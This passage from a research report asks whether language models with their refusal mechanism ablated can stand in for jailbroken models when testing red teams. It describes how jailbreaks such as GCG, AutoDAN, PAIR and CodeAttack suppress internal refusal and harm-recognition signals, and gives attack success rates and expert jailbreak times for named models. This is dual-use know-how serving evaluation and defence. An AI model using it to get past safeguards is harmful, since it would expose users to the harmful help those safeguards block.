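An average of 0.963 still limits how much the rates can vary between prompts. At most 7.4% of the prompts can have rates of 0.5 or less, because if a share *s* did, the average could be at most 1 − 0.5*s*. The variance can be at most 0.963 × 0.037, or 0.036, which is less than a third of the 0.122 measured in unedited copies of these models. Ablation therefore raised the average rate and removed most of the differences between prompts. These limits apply to WildGuard's labels, and the human audits did not include ablated models.

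Ablating a refusal direction from one run also had almost no effect on a model from another, changing the rate for plainly harmful prompts by less than 0.02, as Gupta and colleagues' argument would predict. When Chang and colleagues first rotated the direction to match the second model's activations, ablating it had on average 90% of the effect of ablating the model's own direction. The two runs seem to have similar refusal mechanisms that lie along different directions, even though they fail on partly different prompts.

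A last experiment links those failures to the refusal direction. For models M and O from different pretraining runs on the same data, the researchers measured how far O's activations on each jailbreak prompt extended along O's refusal direction, relative to O's average. They then set M's activations to the equivalent value along M's own refusal direction. This changed the strength of M's refusal signal separately for each prompt, whereas ablation removes the signal for every prompt.

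The edit made M's profile more like O's. In the first three pairs, the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90. Over twelve pairings, the edit closed 49% of the gap between the original correlation and the correlation between two models from the same run. When the researchers assigned O's values to the wrong prompts, M's profile moved away from O's, so the effect depended on matching each value to its prompt. In these small models, about half of the difference between two runs' weaknesses can therefore be changed through the refusal direction at one layer, while the rest depends on something this edit didn't change.

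## Whether jailbreaks disable refusal in the same way as ablation

Ablation makes a model answer direct requests that it would otherwise refuse, whereas a jailbreak disguises the request so that an unmodified model answers it. If both suppress the same internal signal, an organiser might test red teams on an ablated model in place of a jailbroken one, without having to find a jailbreak first.

### The stand-in argument

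The argument is that ablation reproduces what a jailbreak does, because refusal depends on activity along certain directions in a model's activations, and successful jailbreaks lower that activity while ablation removes it.

There is good evidence that refusal in ordinary chat models depends on certain directions in their activations, since ablating a well-chosen direction removes most refusals of forbidden requests. To find out whether jailbreaks reduce activity along these directions, researchers have to record activations while a jailbreak is working.

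Even if jailbreaks lower activity along the refusal direction, they work in the same way as ablation only if that drop is the reason the model answers. A model that fails to notice that a request is harmful will probably also show little activity along the refusal direction, but as a result of that failure. The jailbreak must also leave everything else that affects refusal unchanged, as ablation does.

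Lowering activity along the refusal direction is also different from removing it. In the earlier two-number example, the average component along that direction was 7 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones. A jailbreak that makes a harmful request look harmless along that direction lowers the component from 7 to 2, while ablation sets it to 0 for every request. If the model refuses whenever the component is above 4, it answers the harmful request in both cases, but its internal states differ.

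### Attacks that lower the refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues looked for a drop in activity along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat, using a machine-optimised suffix that reliably stopped the model from refusing. They ran 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, activity along the refusal direction was high for the unchanged requests and for those with a random suffix. With the optimised suffix, it fell to about the level of 128 harmless requests. The random suffixes show that adding text is not enough to cause the drop.

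The researchers then examined *attention heads*, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another, and picked the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew on the tokens of the harmful request, but the optimised suffix shifted their attention to itself, and their contribution fell. So the suffix reduced the signal the heads produced, whereas ablation lets the heads draw on the request and deletes the signal from their output. Arditi and colleagues point out that they studied only one suffix on one model.

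Coalson and Hong measured the same direction under six kinds of attack, including optimised suffixes, human-written templates and persuasion. All six reduced its average activity compared with plain harmful requests, by up to 83%. The drop therefore looks common, but the evidence is still correlational. A causal test would change the activity without changing the prompt. Chang and colleagues came close to this when they transferred refusal-direction values between models. Their results suggest that activity along the direction affects which jailbreaks work but is not the only factor.

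In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that jailbreak prompts lower activity along the refusal direction, and concluded that ablating this direction can simulate the worst a jailbreak could do. Their defence, DeepRefusal, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is ablated at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Since the training data doesn't have to include any particular jailbreak, the defence should work against unfamiliar ones if ablation simulates them accurately. Xie and colleagues report that it cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. Ablation may not account for all of the reduction, because the training also taught models to recover after the opening of a harmful answer had been written for them.

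Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal separately. These are the attack success rates in per cent for Gemma 2 9B:

| Attack | Original model | After DeepRefusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 40.0 | 11.0 |
| Prompts evolved by a program (AutoDAN) | 81.0 | 6.0 |
| Rewording by another language model (PAIR) | 32.0 | 26.0 |
| Human-written templates | 47.1 | 0.5 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 2.9 | 1.1 |
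| Scrambled text (FlipAttack) | 82.0 | 0.0 |

Training against ablation nearly eliminated several attacks that it had not included, which is good evidence that ablation captures something many jailbreaks share. The exception was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target answers. PAIR's success rate fell by only 6 points on one model, though it fell by between a half and five-sixths on the other four. Other defences also worked poorly against PAIR, so it may just be a strong attack. But if ablation simulated the worst case, a model that had learned to refuse under ablation should have resisted PAIR too.

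### Attacks that strengthen the pull to answer

In the earlier formula, ablation lowers the push towards refusing, *s*, but a jailbreak could instead raise the push towards answering, *c*.

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured something close to both quantities for seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models with up to 13 billion parameters. In each model, they identified the attention head that most strongly promoted a refusal word such as "Sorry" on harmful prompts, and the head that most strongly promoted an agreement word such as "Sure" on safe ones. They then recorded both heads' activity during successful jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Llama-2 7B, scaled so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head scores 1 on safe prompts.

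| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful, no attack | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting inside another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |

He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head, but in their measurements some attacks mainly affect only one of the two. GCG and PAIR left Llama-2 7B's refusal head at 0.9997, practically its full strength, while raising the agreement head almost to its level on safe prompts. On the same model, GPTFuzz weakened the refusal head and barely affected the agreement head. Across all the models, the refusal head stayed within 2% of its normal strength on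 harmful prompts in 8 of the 35 combinations of attack and model, four of them on Vicuna 7B.

This seems to contradict the experiment on Qwen, where an optimised suffix removed most of the activity along the refusal direction. Both results could be right. The head is only one contributor to refusal, and others might have become less active while this one did not. The models also differ. And the refusal head is an imperfect measure, because in Llama-3 8B it scored 0.56 even on safe prompts.

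AutoDAN's row looks almost like that of a harmful prompt with no attack, although He and colleagues had checked that the jailbreaks succeeded. This is probably because some jailbroken models begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. In an AutoDAN example that the researchers followed token by token, the refusal signal was strong at the start of the reply and faded before the harmful content began. An ablated model, by contrast, lacks the refusal direction from the first token onwards.

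He and colleagues also trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones. In Llama-2 7B, the probes classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe at every layer, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers. Jailbreaks that the probes rated as safer generally also shifted the two heads more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. The attacks therefore affect the model in partly similar ways, but differ in how completely they disguise the harm.

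Another comparison tells against calling ablation the worst case. Arditi and colleagues compared their ablated models with jailbreaks of the unedited models on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with each model's default system prompt in place:

| Model | Ablation (%) | Suffix optimised for each request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 36.0 |
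| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 83.5 |

The suffixes and ablation worked equally well on Qwen, but the suffixes succeeded eight times as often as ablation on Llama-2 70B, so they must have done something there that deleting the refusal direction did not. A stronger tendency to answer would explain the difference and would fit the activity of the two heads in Llama-2 7B. However, the gap depends on the system prompt, since the ablated Llama-2 models gave harmful answers far more often without one.

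### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could fail to refuse because it does not recognise a request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm but does not act on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found different directions for recognising harm and for refusing, according to a summary in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Both directions come from comparing the same harmful and harmless requests, but at different tokens. The difference at the last token of the user's request mostly reflects whether the model recognises harm, while the difference at the markers between the request and the reply reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

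Chua and colleagues measured both directions under three attacks. DAN prompts the model to play an unrestricted character, PAIR rewords the request, and CodeAttack hides it in a programming task. The table summarises their results for successful jailbreaks at a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Input | Harm recognition | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
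| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |

Ablation most resembles the DAN jailbreak. A classifier could read moral content from ablated models' activations, which suggests that an ablated model can still represent a request as wrong even though it has lost the refusal signal. Under CodeAttack, the model also seems to fail to recognize the harm. CodeAttack prompts land close to harmless ones on both measures, so the model behaves much as it would with an innocent programming question.

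Of the attacks, PAIR gives the least support to using ablation as a stand-in for jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues found that Llama answered under PAIR even though its refusal direction was active. This contradicts their stated finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. Similarly, He and colleagues found that PAIR left the refusal head at more than 90% of its normal strength in four of their five models. Coalson and Hong, by contrast, found that PAIR reduces activity along the refusal direction. They averaged over all layers, while Chua and colleagues focused on late layers and He and colleagues on one head, so the studies may have measured different parts of the same process. It is hard to say more without an experiment that restores the refusal signal during a PAIR attack and checks whether the model then refuses.

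The three signatures are also much less clear in Qwen2.5 7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts both kept moderate to high activity along the harm and refusal directions, and only CodeAttack looked the same as in Llama. Even in Llama, the two directions are nearly perpendicular only in late layers. Around layer 12 of 32 they largely coincide, so an attack can hardly suppress one at that depth without suppressing the other.

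Harm recognition tends to return once the model starts writing. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and found separate harm and refusal directions there too. In replies to DAN and PAIR, both signals were about as strong as for ordinary harmful prompts. In replies to CodeAttack, they were weaker but still above the harmless level. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal comes too late, after the model has committed to answering. A model with the refusal direction ablated throughout would lack that late signal.

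Differences between jailbreaks' signatures matter in practice if they change which defences work. Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B so that harm recognition and refusal would activate together. PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered PAIR's rate to 4.7% and raised CodeAttack's to 45.5%. The researchers' explanation is that CodeAttack activates neither signal enough for the training to strengthen it. Even if that is wrong, such different effects on the two attacks would be surprising if both simply switched off the same signal.

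### A common mechanism across attacks

If every jailbreak worked the same way, a classifier that learned to predict success for some attacks should also predict it for the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts built from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to predict, from the end of the prompt alone, whether the model would give a harmful answer.

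The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two when tested on types of attack seen in training. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where the probes transferred better. The researchers infer that different attacks exploit different features of the model.

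Poor transfer between attacks is weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms than it seems. Suppose that a role-play attack and an encoding attack both work by lowering the refusal signal. A probe trained on the encoding attack might learn only which encodings the model can decode, since that is enough to predict whether the attack succeeds. The probe would then fail to transfer to role play even though the two attacks shared a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

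Steering experiments partly answer this objection. Shifting a model's activations towards what a probe associated with jailbreak success made the model comply with more plain harmful requests, and shifting them the other way made it comply with fewer. So the probes had found features that affect refusal, not just styles of prompt. Nonlinear probes steered the models better than linear ones, which suggests that a single direction describes only part of what makes a jailbreak succeed. But the probes used for steering were trained on every attack, so these results don't explain why the other probes failed to transfer to new ones. A more direct test would predict jailbreak success from activity along the refusal direction alone and check whether the same cut-off works for every attack.

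### How far attacks suppress several directions

Ordinary models may rely so heavily on one refusal direction that any successful attack has to affect it. Coalson and Hong's retraining method gave Llama 3 8B more than one refusal direction. They found ten directions, one in each round of training. Five were clearly active on harmful requests, with cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.03 or less on harmless ones.

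Jailbreak prompts with optimised suffixes suppressed these five directions by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR suppressed the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. No attack fully suppressed all five, so in this model the attacks had a much weaker effect than ablating every direction would.

The larger percentage drops are closer to complete than they sound, because an attack only needs to reach the level of harmless requests, not zero. A fall from 0.075 to 0.03, the top of the harmless range, is a drop of 60%. AutoDAN and PAIR therefore brought the first two directions almost down to the harmless level, and refusal presumably survived because of the remaining directions.

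These measurements also come mostly from failed attacks. The six attacks succeeded on the defended model only 0.5% of the time on average, compared with 10.9% before the extra training. The measurements are good evidence that a jailbreak prompt need not suppress every refusal direction, but they provide little evidence about the internal state of a model that has actually complied. The drop of up to 83% in ordinary models is more relevant to that question, though Coalson and Hong give it as an average over each attack's prompts.

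Ablation did no better than the jailbreaks here. Removing all ten directions together raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model ways of refusing that do not lie along any single direction. If an organiser ablated a model trained like this, it would probably still refuse.

### The same effect on every input

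Suppose, despite the exceptions, that all jailbreaks worked exactly as the stand-in argument requires. Write *g*(*x*) for the component along the refusal direction on input *x*, and let the model refuse whenever *g*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *θ*. Ablation sets *g*(*x*) to 0 for every *x*. An attacker who can only type has to find an input that still asks for the forbidden material and for which

*g*(*x*) ≤ *θ*.

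If jailbreaks disable refusal in the same way as ablation, the jailbroken model and the ablated model are in equivalent states once the attacker has found a jailbreak, but this does not make testing them equivalent. If one in every 1,000 prompts that a tester might try jailbreaks the intact model, a tester choosing at random needs 1,000 attempts on average to get an answer from it, while the ablated model answers on the first attempt. A better tester might need only 20 attempts on the intact model, but would have no advantage on the ablated one.

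Ablation can make a model comply with harmful requests by disabling its refusal mechanism, while a jailbreak can get the same result with a prompt that the mechanism fails to catch. Only a red team that finds such a jailbreak learns anything about what the mechanism misses.

Xie and colleagues can ignore this difference because they want to train a model to keep refusing under any attack, and ablation lets them do this training without collecting jailbreaks. An organiser who gives a red team an ablated model also skips the search for jailbreaks, but that search is the work the red team is there to do.

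## Which red-teaming skills a weakened target tests

A red team given a weakened target does not have to search for a jailbreak, but it still has to decide what to ask, judge whether the answers would help someone do harm, check that a result repeats, work out how far the weakness extends and report it. A weakened target tests some of these skills well, and one or two of them better than an intact model does.

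### Seven skills

| Skill | Does a weakened target exercise it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to ask | Yes, if the organiser scores the requests |
| Searching for an input that works | No |
| Adapting after refusals | Barely |
| Judging whether an answer is real harmful help | Yes |
| Reproducing a result | Only in easy cases |
| Estimating how broad a weakness is | Only whether the team notices that it is general |
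| Reporting | Mostly |

Red-teaming begins with turning a policy into requests. If the policy forbids help with fraud, the team has to work out which kinds of fraud matter and write requests about them. This takes as much thought on a weakened target as on any other, but a weakened target makes it easier for the organiser to see whether the team did it. If a report on an intact model doesn't mention fraud, the team may never have asked about it, or may have asked and been refused. A weakened target answers most direct requests, so the same omission probably means the team never asked.

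A weakened target also answers badly chosen requests. Many of the 160 supposedly forbidden requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined were harmless, such as one about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Unmodified models had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 when asked directly, and as many as 94% in some categories. A team that asked a weakened target only harmless questions would record many successes without eliciting any violations, so the organiser has to score the requests as well as the answers.

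The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a model may answer some malicious requests directly while refusing others of the same kind. On an intact model, part of choosing what to ask is therefore finding the requests the model will answer, and a good team looks for them. A model with its refusals removed answers nearly every request, so the team doesn't need to search.

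Removing refusals also removes the rest of the search for a jailbreak, so a tester who has never heard of jailbreaks does as well as one who knows every published technique. On a real system, that search can take a lot of work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot before it gave instructions it had at first refused to give.

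Adapting means changing the approach when something blocks it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. The attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, but a red team facing refusals needs the same persistence. A weakened target gives the team little to adapt to. Some of the remaining refusals have nothing to do with policy, and the target may comply with others if the team asks again.

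A weakened target does, however, make answers harder to judge. Most outputs from a well-defended model are refusals, which are easy to sort. A weakened target answers nearly every time, and someone has to decide whether each answer gives real harmful help. In Kabir and Tiganj's tests, more than a fifth of the ablated models' compliant answers failed that check, and further training made models invent things far more often. A team that counts every confident answer as a success will do badly if the organiser checks them.

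A weakened target makes results too easy to reproduce. If it answers 75% of direct requests, ten repeats would produce about seven or eight answers even if the team kept poor notes. An attack like CAISI's would fail about half the time, so a developer who tried it only once could miss it. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred tries, the chance of seeing it again in ten more is less than 10%, so the team has to record exactly what it did and how many attempts it made.

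Such a target complies with almost any request, and a competent team should notice this. A team that wraps every request in an elaborate template might report fifty jailbreaks without discovering that the plain requests also work. The target therefore tests whether a team tries plain requests as a control, but not whether it can find the limits of a narrow weakness, which affect how serious a finding is. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announces the tests by Timm and colleagues, reports that expert-built attacks were far more likely than random ones to work in three or more dangerous fields.

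Finally, a weakened target tests some reporting skills. It gives the team many findings to report, so the organiser can check whether the team classifies harms correctly, rates them consistently and records enough for someone else to repeat the work. But the findings all have the same cause, so the organiser learns little about whether the team can explain an unfamiliar weakness to the people who must fix it.

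### Two targets and two teams

Suppose that one target has lost most of its refusals and answers 75% of direct requests. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.75)⁵ = 0.999.

If the organiser passes any team that obtains a forbidden answer, practically every team passes.

Suppose another target refuses every request except those placed in one particular attack template out of 91, the number in Chang and colleagues' study. A team that tries *k* different templates at random finds the right one with probability *k*/91, so a quick team that tries 10 succeeds 11% of the time and a thorough team that tries 60 succeeds 66% of the time.

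Both calculations are simplified. If the model always answers three-quarters of the requests and always refuses the rest, the five attempts on the broad target are not independent. A team that repeated one request five times would then pass only 75% of the time, while a team that tried five different requests would still pass about 99.9% of the time. On the narrow target, the right template may not always work. If it worked half the time and each team tried each template once, the success rates would fall to 5% and 33%, but the thorough team would still be six times as likely to succeed.

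A skilled team that could guess which ten templates were most promising might match a team that tried every template, with a sixth of the attempts. The narrow target therefore measures both judgment and patience, and an organiser who wants to separate them needs to record how many attempts each team made.

Allowing five tries can make a test easy to pass even on an unmodified model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that, in an early AISI test of four models, researchers obtained harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when they repeated the same attacks five times. If one success in five was enough and the tries were independent, an attack that worked 37% of the time on a single try would reach 90%.

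Recent commercial models show that a target can be too easy or too hard to separate red teams by skill. At the rates Timm and colleagues found, a team that tried 50 random combinations of known techniques would find at least one universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 about 96% of the time and on Gemini 3.1 Pro about 60% of the time. A team of experts would almost always succeed on both. Grok would therefore hardly separate the two teams, even though nobody had removed its refusals, while Gemini would separate them somewhat better. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood both kinds of search, so they would not separate the teams at all.

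### What a pass or a failure shows

A *likelihood ratio* compares how probable a result is under two explanations. Here it is the probability of the result for the thorough team divided by its probability for the quick team. A ratio of one means the result doesn't help tell the two teams apart. For this comparison, each team makes the same number of attempts on the broad target as the number of templates it tries on the narrow one.

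| Result | Thorough team (60 attempts) | Quick team (10 attempts) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the broad target | Over 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 1.000001 |
| Passes on the narrow target | 66% | 11% | 6 |
| Fails on the narrow target | 34% | 89% | 0.38 |

Suppose a buyer thinks a team is equally likely to be thorough or quick. If the team passes the test on the broad target, the probability that it is thorough stays at 50%. Passing on the narrow target raises that probability to 86%, and failing lowers it to 28%. Failing on the narrow target is only moderate evidence against a team, because even a thorough team fails a third of the time.

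More tests help only if the targets are narrow. Take five narrow targets with unrelated weaknesses, and suppose that a team finds three of them. The likelihood ratio is

6³ × 0.38² ≈ 32,

so the buyer should now be about 97% confident that the team is the thorough one. A hundred passes on broad targets would leave the ratio at about 1.0001.

Failure on the broad target is another matter. A working team that makes five attempts fails only once in 1,024 tests. A team with a broken process might fail much more often. Perhaps its software sends the prompts to the wrong model, its judge labels every answer a refusal, or its testers only ask harmless questions. If such a team fails half the time, a failure is

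0.5 ÷ (1/1,024) = 512

times as likely from a broken process as from a working one. If the buyer had thought there was a 1% chance of a broken process, that chance is now 84%. A pass would have lowered it only from 1% to 0.5%.

One-half is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. If a broken process fails only 10% of the time, it is still about 100 times as likely to fail as a working one, and the buyer's estimate rises from 1% to 51%.

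A team may also find nothing because the organiser set up the target badly. With its default system prompt left in place, Arditi and colleagues' ablated Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of direct requests. At that rate, five independent attempts would have a 20% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, so most competent teams would fail a test meant to be easy. Before blaming a team for finding nothing, an organiser should try its own direct requests on the target, using exactly the configuration the teams will receive.

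In the water-testing example, a weakened target is like a sample with so much lead that any working instrument should detect it. A laboratory that reports no lead in that sample has a serious problem, but one that detects it may still miss the small amounts found in ordinary drinking water.

### What weakened targets are good for

A weakened target can help catch broken red-teaming processes, which is especially useful because red teams increasingly rely on software that can fail unnoticed. It also allows more precise checks of whether a team asks about enough kinds of harm and judges the answers correctly.

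The first skill is harm coverage. Suppose the organiser and the team agree on 40 topics that the policy covers, and the team's report has findings in 25. If the target answers 75% of direct requests in every topic, it would refuse all of three different requests about a missing topic only 1.6% of the time. The team therefore almost certainly asked too little about the other 15 topics or misjudged the answers. This inference holds only if the remaining refusals are not concentrated in a few topics, which the organiser can check beforehand.

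The organiser can test a team's judge in a similar way. It collects answers from the weakened target, has experts decide which ones give real help with causing harm, and compares their decisions with the judge's. The comparison gives the judge's TPR and FPR, which are used in the earlier formula for a judge's errors.

These checks need many successful answers, which a weakened target produces in few attempts. With 200 real successes, the organiser could estimate a true positive rate of around 90% to within about four percentage points. Kabir and Tiganj's ablated Qwen2.5 7B produced validated harmful output for 54% of prompts, so about 370 prompts would be enough to get 200 successes. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded on an intact model, the organiser would need about 200,000 attempts.

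A judge that does well on these answers may still do badly on others. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's errors can depend on both the model and the attack. For example, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for harmful help, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, the judge counted replies containing only an end-of-text marker until the researchers filtered them out. A jailbroken model may also refuse before it complies, or answer in code. An organiser who tests the judge only on a weakened target's plain answers will miss these kinds of errors.

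A model without safeguards can also serve as a standard for judging jailbreaks. AISI counts a universal jailbreak as strong if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. The comparison helps because a model can comply with a request and still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use. The weakened model is a fair standard only if removing its safeguards has not reduced its abilities, which favours ablation over supervised fine-tuning.

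A weakened target is realistic for some red-teaming work. If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can remove its refusals with few resources and switch off any outer safeguards. The developer wants to know what the model can do for someone who has done this. Finding out mainly requires skill in choosing harmful tasks and judging the answers, and a weakened target tests both.

### Comparing the scores of two teams

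Organisers will want to rank teams, and attack success rate looks like a convenient measure. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and *measurement validity* means that they estimate those quantities accurately. The researchers discuss comparisons between systems or attack methods, but the same conditions apply to teams.

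Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is the study that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for its own attack and 31% for machine-optimised suffixes. The study sampled 392 replies per request for its own attack but only one for the suffix attack. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing how many patients survive two years on one treatment with how many survive three years on another. Larger samples would make both figures more precise, but they still wouldn't be comparable.

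Two equally good red teams could easily repeat the mistake if one counted single attempts and the other counted a request as answered whenever any of five attempts worked.

Even a shared limit on attempts may not be enough if the teams can change the model's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled replies from two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, some of which made the replies more random. The success rate for a single reply stayed around 20%, except at the highest levels of randomness, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with randomness.

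More randomness in a model's replies can raise the share of requests it answers at least once over many tries, even if the average success rate for a single reply stays the same. Suppose there are only two requests. With little randomness, the model answers one of them 40% of the time and the other never, so 49 replies to each request will almost certainly get an answer to only one. With more randomness, it answers them 30% and 10% of the time, so 49 replies to each will almost certainly get answers to both. The average for a single reply is 20% in both cases. A team that knew to increase the randomness would score twice as high over 49 replies without having found a better attack.

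Before comparing two teams, then, an organiser needs to fix four things:

- which outputs count as real harmful help, based on the developer's policy;
- the range of forbidden requests that the score should represent;
- the access, time, settings and number of attempts that each team gets;
- how the results of individual attempts combine into one score.

The first two come with a further requirement that the actual judge and the actual requests match what the organiser meant to measure. Judges can fail here in a way that favours one team. Suppose that both teams obtain real harmful help in half of their attempts, and the judge recognises 90% of these successes. One team's failures are plain refusals, of which the judge wrongly counts 5% as successes. The other team's failures are invented answers, of which it wrongly counts 60%. The expected scores are

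0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.475

and

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The second team looks much better only because its failures are more convincing. This is a particular danger with weakened targets because they readily invent answers. The organiser should measure the judge's errors separately for each team and correct for them.

The choice of prompts can also favour one side. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models told to jailbreak past GPT models, and that the earlier models should therefore score lower. If OpenAI built the cyber tests the same way, part of the gap between Astra and Sol reflects how it chose the prompts. Similarly, an organiser would bias a comparison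 of red teams by using one team's tools to find the weakness that all the teams must look for.

OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that change their approach in response to its replies. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that refused 91.5% of independent attempts would pass a ten-attempt test only 41% of the time. A score that depends on the attacker's budget is also better for comparing red teams than a single percentage, because it shows whether one team is ahead from the start or catches up after more attempts.

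Another drawback of counting successes is that a team can find many variants of one jailbreak. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares searches that use the same number of queries and ranks findings by severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility.

A success rate on a weakened target does not measure search skill. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining harmful output as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition perfectly, but it has nothing to do with safety. Counting any answer from a weakened target as evidence of search skill has the same fault. If the model answers 75% of direct requests, two teams that ask sensible questions will both score about 75%, because the score measures how readily the model answers.

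An organiser could make the test harder by asking teams to get an answer to every request on a list. The 25% of requests that the model still refuses might then show which teams are more skilled, but only if it refuses the same ones each time. If its refusals vary at random, a team with no skill can get answers to about 99.9% of the list by trying each request five times.

### Expert time on deployed systems

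Published figures for deployed systems suggest roughly how much searching for jailbreaks a red team skips when its target is weakened. AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024–2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the later one, which took more than seven hours. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

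A more recent figure is similar. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* probably describes the same exercise. It reports that experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, but doesn't include how long this took.

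A rough model shows what these times imply for a test. Suppose that a team is equally likely to succeed in every hour that it keeps working, and that it needs *T* hours on average. The probability of success within *t* hours is then

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

If teams took 10 minutes on average to succeed, practically all of them would pass a two-hour test. If they took seven hours on average, only 25% would pass the same test, and 68% would pass if given an eight-hour day. AISI's times come from single tests, so they may be far from the averages. Still, a short test on the earlier system would have had much the same fault as a test on a weakened target.

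How long experts need to jailbreak a model depends heavily on what they attack. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some developers and about five hours for others. Jailbreaks for requests outside the best-defended subjects can be much easier. Experts also jailbreak models with public weights very quickly. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness to attack, so an organiser who wants a difficult target cannot simply choose the most capable model.

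Cost is another measure of effort. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI puts the cost at more than $14,200. That figure is only a lower limit for this kind of search. Experts who adapt to a model's replies might succeed for less, or might need something beyond any combination of known techniques.

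These figures also depend on who did the work. AISI's specialists are probably faster than most commercial red teams, but a time of seven hours doesn't show how much was due to the system and how much to the expert. To separate the two, several teams would have to attack the same system under the same conditions.

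## Evidence from planted software bugs and planted model behaviours

A proficiency test is useful only if the teams that find planted flaws also tend to find natural ones. The closest evidence comes from software testing, where researchers have used artificial bugs since at least the 1990s, and from recent work on language models with hidden behaviours. These studies compare automated bug finders, collections of software tests and AI auditors, but none of them tests commercial red teams.

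### Bugs injected into working programs

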